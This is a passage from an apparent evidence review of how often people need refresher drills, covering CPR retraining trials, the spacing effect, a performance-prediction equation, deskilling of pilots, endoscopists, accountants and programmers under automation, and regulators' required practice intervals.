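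Silva and colleagues defend the use of feedback on the grounds that staff at their institution have a device that gives it during real resuscitations. Testing people with the device makes sense if they will always have it, because it is then a job aid. But only 3 of the 43 students had used one on a real patient. The trial gives some support to a six-month interval for people who will have live feedback, but very little for people who won't.

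### Dropout, cost and the official recommendations

Gugelmin-Almeida and colleagues found 21 studies of retraining in child CPR, covering more than 3,000 health workers. Most studies used monthly or more frequent sessions, and most sessions lasted less than an hour. The team concluded that as little as two minutes of training a month could improve performance, but found no strong evidence for any ideal interval. A schedule only works if people keep attending, and frequent sessions can lead to high dropout. Hospitals must also pay for staff to cover for colleagues who are training.

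In one of the reviewed studies, Bishop and colleagues (2018) gave 62 intensive care nurses two minutes of CPR practice a month with live feedback. The share of their CPR within the target range was 29% before training, 46% after one session and 74% after four. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same number of sessions spread over a year would have worked as well.

Voluntary practice is cheaper but seems to achieve little. Chang and colleagues (2019) let 920 health workers practise CPR as often as they wanted for eight months, and displayed their scores on a public leaderboard for half of that time. The workers practised about twice on average in each four-month phase. The leaderboard did not increase this, and performance did not improve. Managers should therefore schedule drills rather than only provide access to a manikin.

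More practice also does not guarantee better care. Donoghue and colleagues (2021) had 253 hospital staff practise every three months. Their scores on the manikin improved, but the depth of their compressions on real patients did not. In a 2015 study by Mduma and colleagues, staff at one hospital practised newborn resuscitation for three to five minutes a week, and deaths within 24 hours of birth fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital could explain the improvement.

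Yeung and colleagues reviewed 17 studies for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which assesses the evidence behind national guidelines. Their 2020 draft recommendation is that courses may spread training over time (spaced learning) instead of giving it all at once. The recommendation is weak, is based on evidence of very low certainty, and does not include a specific interval. The studies were too different to pool, and none measured the quality of real resuscitations or survival with good brain function.

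The American Heart Association's *Resuscitation Organizations Agree* compares the association's advice with that of other bodies from the same period. The association considered spaced learning reasonable and advised adding brief, frequent sessions that repeat earlier material. The European and British councils also favoured spreading training over time and retraining often. The association has turned this advice into a programme in which staff practise at their workplace every quarter, with live feedback, instead of taking a course every couple of years.

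Quarterly practice is a compromise between skill and attendance. It gave better scores than half-yearly practice in the American follow-up, and in Sullivan's trial it was almost as good as practice every two months. But only about a quarter of the staff who practised quarterly in the 2019 trial reached the excellent standard. A hospital that needs most of its staff at that level would have to get them to practise monthly and keep them from dropping out. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (2026), a systematic review, also found better retention with spaced training, but many of its studies followed people only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

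### The spacing effect

Spreading out the same amount of practice can improve retention, which psychologists call the spacing effect. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, reviewed 317 experiments in which people learned material such as word lists or facts. On average, people recalled 47% of the material when they studied it on two separate occasions, compared with 37% when they studied it for the same length of time in one session. Spacing failed to improve recall in only 12 of 271 comparisons.

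The best gap between study sessions depends on how long the memory has to last. Researchers tested this by using experiments that had tried several gaps to calculate how much recall rose or fell with each increase in the gap. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Time between last study session and test | Gap longer by 1–15 minutes | Gap longer by 1 day | Gap longer by 2–28 days | Gap longer by 29–84 days |
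|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +6.4 | +17.5 | | |
| 2–28 days | +1.5 | +10.3 | +3.5 | |
| 30 days or more | | +6.5 | +9.0 | −0.6 |

For a test within four weeks, adding a day to the gap between drills helped most. For a test at least a month away, adding between two days and four weeks helped most, although the advantage over adding one day could be due to chance. Adding more than four weeks gave no further gain. Longer gaps therefore help only up to a point, and the best gap is longer when the test is further away.

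There is little evidence on the spacing effect over the long gaps that matter in drill planning. About 80% of the comparisons tested people within a day, and only 4% tested them after more than a month. The experiments also had a final test on a known date, whereas a real failure can happen at any time. In a repeating schedule, a longer gap between drills may strengthen memory, but it also lengthens the time the skill has to last. The spacing effect is a good reason to split the first course into several sessions, but it cannot be used to set the longest safe interval between drills, which depends on how soon people fall below the standard.

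Cepeda and colleagues looked only at verbal recall because it had by far the most studies and other experiments used tasks and scores too varied to combine. Earlier reviews of physical skills had disagreed. A 1988 review concluded that spacing improves both the learning and the retention of movements, while a 1987 review found little or no effect on learning. A 1999 review found that longer gaps gave smaller benefits for skills such as typing, gymnastics and music. Many experiments were also flawed because researchers retrained people until they were perfect. People with longer gaps had forgotten more and so received more practice, which could have caused any advantage attributed to spacing.

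A few CPR trials have tested spacing on hands-on skills. In a 2019 trial by Patocka and colleagues, 49 ambulance staff took a 14-hour course in child resuscitation, either in four weekly sessions or over two consecutive days. Three months later, the two groups were equally good at compressions, but the weekly group was better at ventilating with a bag and mask and at putting a needle into bone to give fluids. Spacing may therefore help more with delicate or complicated steps than with a simple repeated movement, but the trial was too small to settle this.

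### Setting each person's next drill from past scores

People forget at different rates, so a fixed interval is too long for some staff and too short for others. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Predictive Performance Equation, which uses a person's past scores to estimate how fast they forget. *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Gluck, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works.

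The equation first calculates an activation, A, a number that represents the strength of the skill. It rises with practice and falls with time:

$$A = (N+a)^{0.1}\; T^{-d}$$

N is the number of practice sessions so far, and a allows for experience before the records began. T is the average age of the sessions, with recent sessions counting for more. If session i took place tᵢ days ago, then

$$T = \sum_i w_i t_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{t_i^{-0.6}}{\sum_j t_j^{-0.6}}$$

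The decay rate d depends on the gaps between past sessions, which is how the equation includes the spacing effect:

$$d = b + m \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{\ln(\text{gap})}$$

Here b and m differ from person to person, and longer past gaps make d smaller, so the skill fades more slowly. The last step turns the activation into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta-A)/s}}$$

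θ is the activation at which the predicted score is 50%, and s controls how sharply the score changes around that point.

Suppose a nurse has practised on days 0, 7 and 37, and the fitted values are a = 1, b = 0.05, m = 0.10, θ = 0.65 and s = 0.06. These values are invented for illustration, and the example counts time in days. To predict the nurse's score 90 days after the last session:

1. The gaps were 7 and 30 days. The average of 1/ln(7) and 1/ln(30) is 0.404, so d = 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.404 = 0.090.
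2. The sessions are now 90, 120 and 127 days old, and their weighted average age T is 111 days.
3. The activation is (3 + 1)^0.1 × 111^−0.090 = 1.149 × 0.653 = 0.75.
4. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^((0.65 − 0.75)/0.06)) = 0.84, or 84 out of 100.

Repeating the calculation for later dates shows when the score will fall to the pass mark of 75, and the next drill is due on that date. The second schedule in the table is for a nurse with the same fitted values who did all three sessions within two weeks.

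| Days since last session | Predicted score, sessions on days 0, 7 and 37 | Predicted score, sessions on days 0, 7 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93 | 92 |
| 90 | 84 | 77 |
| 180 | 73 | 61 |
| Next drill due | After 165 days | After 99 days |

Moving the third session back by about three weeks delays the next drill by more than two months. A test a month after the last session would not reveal the difference, because the two nurses would score almost the same.

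The model cannot reliably estimate a person's four values (a, b, m and θ) from only a few scores. Gluck and colleagues therefore started with typical values from an earlier CPR study and adjusted them using each person's scores. Predictions for a new person mostly reflect the earlier group at first, then depend more on that person's own scores as they accumulate.

Gluck and colleagues applied the equation to students in the Netherlands who had learned CPR for a German driving licence. Fifty started, and 35 remained after three sessions. Only two reached the pass mark on the first test. The model predicted better first scores than nearly everyone achieved, because the earlier group had started from a higher level. Its predictions became more accurate over the first day, and came to be about as likely to be too high as too low. Adding the approximate date of each student's licence training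 made the predictions worse under both assumptions the researchers tried about how much students had learned from it. A manager starting such a system should therefore test people before any refresher training, not estimate their skills from training records. The team predicted each student's score about a year later but published the article before running that test, so it does not show how accurate the model is over a year.

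The American follow-up provides better evidence. In it, the laboratory's scheduling tool, the Predictive Performance Optimizer, used the same approach for a third of the students. Students whose compression scores had not settled above 75 had to come back after seven days. The others returned on the date when the model predicted their scores would fall to 75, or after six months if that came first. No student had more than ten sessions in the year.

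| Schedule | Sessions in the year | Compression scores at one year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 4 | Better than every 6 months |
| Every 6 months | 2 | Lowest average |
| Set by the model | 3.28 on average | Better than every 6 months, no different from every 3 months |

Scores in the model's group also varied less than in either of the other groups, so fewer students were far below the pass mark. In an emergency, that matters more than a high average. The model's group had only about 18% fewer sessions than the quarterly group, and 64% more than the half-yearly group. The article says that only 14% of the model's students needed more sessions than the half-yearly group, but by its own counts 48% did. The 14% is the share who needed more than the quarterly group's four sessions.

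The first intervals that the model set were mostly close to either the seven-day minimum or the six-month maximum. A department without the software may therefore get much of the benefit by bringing people back after a week if they fail and after six months if they pass comfortably. Oermann and colleagues did not test this rule, so staff who barely pass would need an interval shorter than six months until the department has scores of its own.

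The trial compared schedules but did not report how close each predicted score came to the real one. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, helped fund the trial and had a research agreement with the Air Force laboratory. The Air Force researchers who worked on the model were co-authors, so an independent trial would be valuable.

The quality of the model's dates also depends on the score it uses, which in this trial covered only compressions. Students on its schedule did not have reliably better ventilation scores than those who practised every six months. Ventilations take longer to learn than compressions and, in the 2020 trial, had dropped much further after a month. The model could therefore schedule someone's next practice six months away because their compressions were good, while their ventilations fell below the standard. For any other emergency procedure, the score that sets the next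 date should measure the part that people lose first.

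## Allowing for skills that automation has taken over

Most retention studies test people who have stopped doing a task, but staff who supervise software are still partly involved in it. An airline pilot watches the autopilot fly on every trip, and a doctor whose screen highlights suspicious tissue still looks at the tissue. If watching counts as practice, these people need few extra drills, but otherwise they may not have practised for years despite working regularly.

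Most of the evidence comes from pilots and doctors. Airline pilots who rely on automation seem to keep their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but many make mistakes when they have to track their own position or work out what has failed. Studies of doctors who use AI have produced conflicting results.

### Pilots after a break from flying

Early research dealt with complete breaks from practice. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly proficiently by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, provided they had learned to do so well. But they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising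 abnormal situations.

Prophet came to a similar conclusion in a 1976 review of research on flying skills. According to Leonidov's summary in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025), pilots kept much of their hand control after six months without practice, but their cognitive skills deteriorated within a few months.

A later experiment suggests that lost manual flying skills also come back quickly. In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) reports on the 38 novices who learned to hold a simulated aircraft steady and returned up to six months later. They lost skill fastest at the start of the break and regained it faster than they had first learned it. Wijlens warns that a reliable forgetting curve would need more people and breaks of up to several years.

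### What airline pilots could still do by hand

Airline pilots rarely stop flying altogether, so Casner's team tested whether automation had the same effect as a break. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours in their careers and 623 hours in the past year. In a full simulator, the pilots flew into an airport that most of them didn't know, with different systems switched off. The researchers counted an error as significant if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, with similar limits for course and position.

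The table shows how often pilots made significant errors. For hand control, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. For navigation, they used radio beacons instead of the flight computer. For diagnosis, the researchers secretly made an instrument fail and disabled the system that would normally warn the crew. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing, climbs away and follows a set route.

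| Skill | Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Staying on course on arrival | 2% (1 of 48) |
| Hand control | Holding altitude on arrival | 10% (5 of 48) |
| Hand control | Holding speed on arrival | 15% (7 of 48) |
| Hand control | Holding speed in a missed approach | 38% (12 of 32) |
| Navigation | Tuning the beacon | 6% (1 of 16) |
| Navigation | Setting the course for the final approach | 25% (4 of 16) |
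| Navigation | Recognising where to abandon the landing | 44% (7 of 16) |
| Navigation | Flying the right heading afterwards | 38% (6 of 16) |
| Diagnosis | Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 75% (12 of 16) |
| Diagnosis | Holding heading with a faulty heading indicator | 38% (6 of 16) |
| Diagnosis | Avoiding a stall warning with all airspeed readings wrong | 94% (15 of 16) |

The pilots made errors on 34 of the 336 assignments they flew by hand without the flight director (10%), and on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%). The error rate was 31% on the four navigation tasks that depend on knowing where the aircraft is and what comes next. Only one pilot finished the navigation test without a mistake.

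Nearly all the pilots tuned the radio equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work it. They went wrong when they should have checked the chart, worked out where they were and decided what to do next. This resembles the soldiers' errors, because nothing prompts a pilot to make the next course change, whereas a pilot who lets the aircraft bank can see it on the instruments and correct it.

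In the diagnosis test, every pilot but one said aloud in each case that something was wrong, but many did not then compare the faulty instrument with the others. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots had 4 to 13 stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and only five of the 16 added thrust after the first warning.

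The study did not measure the same pilots before they used automation and had no comparison group of pilots who still fly without it, so it cannot show how much of the error rate is due to lost skill. Some of the tests would be hard for any pilot, particularly the one in which every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. The second pilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and was told not to point out mistakes, so a real crew would probably catch more of them. The difference between hand control and navigation is still informative, because the same 16 pilots took both tests.

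The study is less informative about how much practice pilots need. The researchers found no link between recent practice and errors in hand control on arrival or approach, but practice history was self-reported. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever flew with the autopilot and flight director both off to keep in practice, and none said they practised navigating by radio beacon alone. Seven said their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes, and they did no better in the diagnosis test than the other nine. By the formula used for the Brazilian CPR trial, groups of seven and nine could reliably reveal only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

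### Mind-wandering while the computer flies

Pilots are supposed to follow what the flight computer is doing. When it plans a descent, for example, they should check the plan with a rough calculation of their own. Pilots who did this conscientiously would practise navigation on every flight.

About every two minutes, Casner's team asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Mind-wandering was not similarly correlated with errors in hand control.

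With 16 pilots, the correlation of 0.56 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.83. It may arise because pilots who stop following the flight computer gradually lose the ability to navigate, as Casner and colleagues suggest. Or it may arise because easily distracted pilots were just as distracted during the test and made mistakes for that reason, even though their skills were intact.

### Does recent hand flying help?

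In a 2010 study, Ebbatson, Harris, Huddlestone and Sears examined airline pilots' recent flying and manual handling. Casner and colleagues report that the pilots in that study were rusty but made few errors that would matter in operation. Leonidov lists the 2010 study among those that found a measurable decline in manual control among pilots with little recent hand flying. He also lists Casner's study, which found no such link, so the list is weak support for the claim.

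Leonidov also proposes a training programme for airline pilots, using an exponential forgetting curve to work out how often they should practise. He sets the lowest acceptable skill at 80% of the starting level and assumes that cognitive flying skills fall by about 30% in four months, so a pilot would reach that limit after two and a half months. He attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, but they tested each pilot only once and their article contains no such figure. The two-and-a-half-month interval is therefore based on an assumption, and airlines should not treat it as a finding.

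His accident figures have a similar weakness. He counts 73 events between 2010 and 2024 in which a commercial jet went out of control, and links 41 of them to poor manual skill. But that category includes crews who were slow to recognise what the aircraft was doing, which is a cognitive error. An airline that responded only with more hand-flying practice might therefore miss part of the problem.

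### Two studies of doctors who use AI

Skill before and after automation is easier to measure in colonoscopy, because hospitals record what doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now draw a box around anything in the camera image that looks like a growth. Two research teams have checked what happens to experienced doctors' detection rates when the software is off.

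Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. Every doctor had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the AI was available on some days but not others (Lenharo 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

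Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, had a detection rate of 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of the differences was statistically significant.

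Both teams report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding something in two periods. A ratio of 1 means no change. Before the AI, the Polish doctors found an adenoma in 226 colonoscopies and none in 569, which gives odds of 0.40. Afterwards the odds were 145 to 503, or 0.29. Dividing 0.29 by 0.40 gives an odds ratio of about 0.73, or 0.69 after adjusting for other factors.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
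|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Design | Records from three months before and three months after | Planned study with three phases in a fixed order |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the doctor |
| AI during the "after" period | Still in use for other colonoscopies | Removed |
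| Detection without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The Polish result looks like a clear loss and the Norwegian one like no change, but the intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A direct test of the difference uses the logarithms of the odds ratios:

$$z = \frac{\ln 0.93 - \ln 0.69}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}, \qquad SE = \frac{\ln(\text{upper limit}) - \ln(\text{lower limit})}{3.92}$$

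The standard errors are 0.099 for Norway and 0.132 for Poland, which gives z = 1.8 for the difference between the two estimates. If the true effects were the same, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other. The test is approximate because the Polish figure is adjusted for other factors and the Norwegian one is not.

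The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss. The lower end of its interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall. The study had only six doctors, so each one strongly affects the average. Detection fell for three and rose for three, with changes ranging from a drop of 7.6 percentage points to a rise of 13.4.

The two teams also measured different things. The Norwegian registry counts only polyps of at least 5 mm. In an Italian-led trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, and the gain came mostly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. If doctors come to rely on the software for tiny growths, they would get worse at finding them, and the Norwegian measure would miss much of that decline. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that very small polyps rarely become cancer, so the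 missed decline would also be less dangerous.

The Polish study had no comparison group, and Sánchez points out that a general trend, the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. For example, centres might have used the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the examinations without AI. Adjustment can correct for this only if the records include the relevant differences between patients.

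The two studies disagree even though they share a co-author, Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo. His Norwegian team thinks timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, so their exposure to it was stronger. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and any loss of skill may have faded.

The Norwegian analysis cannot test that idea because it treats each doctor's whole final phase as one period. Experienced doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies in that phase, which gave them plenty of time to recover. The problem resembles the averaging fault that Ackerman and Tatel found in retention studies. Comparing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after the removal with the rest would be closer to a cold test, but the team would have to pool the doctors to get enough cases.

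In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and also found no decline in detection without it. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which would hide any loss.

### Lost skill or lower attention

The Polish doctors had little chance to forget how to find adenomas. They still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after it arrived, compared with 42 in the three months before. Tatel's data suggest that even occasional use slows the loss of a skill, and these doctors used theirs several times a month.

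Lower attention fits the short timescale better. According to Lenharo, the Polish team suggests that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya's team in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to show a box may search less thoroughly when it is off.

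An experiment with breast X-rays shows how easily people could mistake lower attention for lost skill. Sánchez describes ten British readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers had the skill to find many of these cancers, but they found fewer when using software that had missed them. The test set contained far more AI errors than normal work would, so the size of the fall doesn't carry over to a clinic.

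Neither explanation has been tested directly. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, says it is uncertain whether the fall in detection reflects changes in focus or in where doctors look. The two may also merge over time, since searching the whole screen is a habit that a doctor could lose.

Whether doctors have lost skill or are paying less attention matters when planning drills, because a drill can hide an attention problem. A doctor who knows an examination is a test will probably search carefully and score well, then search less carefully on an ordinary day without AI. If the Polish doctors' detection fell because they were paying less attention, a yearly drill would neither reveal nor fix the problem. Regular working sessions without AI might help, but the Polish doctors had such sessions and their detection still fell.

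Monitoring one doctor's ordinary detection rate is impractical. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the change and 820 after. At the rate the Polish doctors were doing them, each set would take one doctor about five years. Hospitals would have to pool results across many doctors, or give each doctor recorded examinations in which the number of adenomas is already known. Recordings are quicker, but doctors would know they were being tested.

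### Accountants who lost their software

A longer period of automation can do more damage to skills. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had handled the accounting for its fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, whose cost a company spreads over several years. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not automate this work, so accountants had to calculate the yearly write-offs themselves, usually in a spreadsheet.

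The researchers interviewed 16 people, including some at the software's supplier, between November 2016 and April 2017. The accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex manual procedures. They thought they were likely to make mistakes, which is serious because accountants can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports. A later article by Aalto University goes further, saying that staff could no longer perform core accounting tasks.

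This evidence is weaker than a retention experiment would provide. In the first round of 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the old software, and only two of those worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody tested the accountants before or after the automation, so the findings depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Some of their difficulties may also have come from learning a new system at the same time.

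The most useful finding is that nobody noticed the loss of skill while the software was running. A follow-up article, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes a cycle in which relying on automation makes staff and the organisation complacent. People then pay less attention to what the software is doing, stop maintaining their own competence and check its results less carefully, which makes them rely on it more. Because workers and managers may both miss the erosion, a manager needs to watch staff try to do the job by hand rather than ask whether they still could.

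Over more than ten years of automation, the company may also have hired accountants who never did the calculations by hand. They would have no skill to lose, but would look just as helpless as colleagues who had forgotten how.

### Skills that people never learned

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Failure to learn means never acquiring the skill because a machine was already doing the task during training. The two look the same in a cold test, but research on savings shows that a person who once had the skill can usually relearn it quickly. A person who never had it needs a full course, and a 20-minute refresher would probably achieve little.

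The clearest experiment on failure to learn is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. It gave 52 software engineers two programming tasks that required a code library none of them had used. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising AI would need most.

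The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, a gap equal to about a quarter of the other group's score. Some reports wrongly describe this as 17% lower. The effect size is large, at 0.74, and the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Because the quiz came straight after the tasks, the trial shows that people learned less in one session, not that engineers who already knew the library would have lost that knowledge.

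Engineers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and the better ones may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

Other trials also found that the effect of AI help on later unaided work depended on how people used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's work at the time but made them worse afterwards without it (d of about −0.42), mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain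 remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

Work done with AI is also a poor guide to what someone can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people scored systematically higher with AI than after it was removed. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The people who asked may have been weaker from the start, so the AI did not necessarily cause the gap.

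*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained conventionally, all with at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Over their first 1,000 colonoscopies each without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to examine the bowel. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully.

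This comparison covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not assigned at random, so it is weaker than it looks. If the detection rates of equally well-trained doctors varied with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two groups of three would differ by at least 5.3 points about one time in five by chance. The real variation may be larger, since the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rates ranged from 12% to 37% before they used AI.

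Still, AI could plausibly help a trainee doctor and harm a trainee programmer because of how each uses it. The colonoscopy software drew attention to a spot, but the trainee had to steer the camera, look at the tissue and decide, with a supervisor present. An engineer who asks an assistant for finished code can skip the thinking that the quiz later tested.

Pilots may have lost some skills and never properly learned others. All 16 of Casner's pilots said they had received considerable training in navigating by radio beacon, so their navigation errors probably reflect lost skill. Three did not say the same about diagnosing puzzling instrument readings, so some of the diagnosis errors may come from skills they never had. Casner and colleagues also warn that their reassuring result for hand control depends on thorough early training. If flying schools cut back on hand flying, the next generation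 of pilots may not learn the skill well enough to retain it.

### Which parts of a job need their own drills

The studies give a manager some basis for dividing up an automated job, but most of the advice in this table is judgement based on indirect evidence.

| Part of the job | Does supervising the machine keep it alive? | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation and the next step | Apparently not, especially if attention wanders | Running a whole task without the computer's map, plan or prompts |
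| Working out what has failed | Apparently not, and drills on a few familiar faults may not help | Different faults each time, with the automatic warnings off |
| Calculations the software does | Probably not over several years, and nobody may notice | A complete calculation by hand, using real figures |
| Spotting things that AI normally highlights | Uncertain, because the Polish and Norwegian results differ | Whole working sessions without AI, and tests on recorded cases |
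| Hand control that people once learned well | Mostly, with some rustiness | Occasional practice during the busiest part of the task |
| Anything staff have only ever done with the software | They have no skill to keep alive | The full original course, then drills |

The pilots' speed errors are the reason for the advice about the busiest part of the task. Pilots flying without the flight director broke the speed limits on 38% of assignments during a missed approach, compared with 15% on arrival. A calm hand-control drill would therefore make them look better than they would be in a real emergency.

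Casner and colleagues see two ways to protect the cognitive skills. Pilots could practise them more often, in flight, in training or on computer-based simulators, or they could supervise the automation more actively. An active supervisor might work out the next step before looking at the computer's answer. An accountant, for example, could estimate the year's write-off before opening the report. This would take little extra time and give people practice on every shift. But Casner and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether people can get better at monitoring a system that rarely fails, since minds tend to wander when nothing goes wrong.

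Until someone shows that active supervision maintains skill in tracking, diagnosis and calculation, a manager should count time spent supervising as time without practice. The gap in practice starts when the person last did the work without the machine, so a pilot who flew 600 hours last year might have a ten-year gap in unaided navigation.

There is no good evidence on how often such drills are needed. None of the studies of pilots, doctors, accountants or engineers assigned people who work with automation to different drill intervals and compared the results. Leonidov's intervals come from a curve, and *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) surveyed lung specialists about ways to reduce the risk of deskilling but did not test those methods. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The CPR trials remain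 the best comparison of drill intervals, but they cannot show whether people who work beside a machine every day need drills more often than people who just rarely use a skill.

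## Practice intervals that regulators already require

Regulators of aviation, nuclear power, electricity and shipping set practice intervals for rarely used skills. A manager could use one of these intervals as a precedent, but some of the rules require people to pass a test, while others only require them to attend.

The table compares US rules for three industries with the international rules for ships' crews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid, which become enforceable in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, is the main treaty on ship safety.

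| Skill | Interval | Performance or attendance | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline take-offs and landings (14 CFR 121.439) | Three of each in the preceding 90 days | Only doing them, unless the pilot has lapsed | The airline, or a check pilot after a lapse |
| Airline emergency and instrument flying (14 CFR 121.441) | Captains: a check every 12 months, and a check or simulator training every six. Other pilots: a check or simulator training every 12 | Performance at each check | A check pilot or FAA inspector |
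| Operating a reactor, including emergencies (10 CFR 55.59) | Operating test every year, written examination at least every two years | Performance | The plant, under a programme the NRC has approved, or the NRC itself |
| Staying active as a reactor operator (10 CFR 55.53) | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter | Attendance | The plant |
| Restoring the grid from the control room (EOP-005-3) | Training every year | Attendance | NERC or its regional body |
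| Restoring the grid in the field, or starting a blackstart generator (EOP-005-3) | Two hours every two calendar years | Attendance | NERC or its regional body |
| Abandoning ship and fighting a fire (SOLAS) | One drill of each kind a month for every crew member | Taking part | The ship's flag state and port inspectors |

### Passing a test or turning up

US regulations let an airline use a pilot only if the pilot has made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly in the preceding 90 days (eCFR, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*). Nobody has to grade the take-offs and landings, and the pilot can do them in an approved simulator.

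A pilot who misses the quota has to make three take-offs and landings under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach at the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot then has to certify that the pilot is proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first. These rules apply even to a pilot who is one day past the 90-day limit.

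Relief pilots on long international flights often need to renew their landings this way, and many domestic pilots also had to during the pandemic, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

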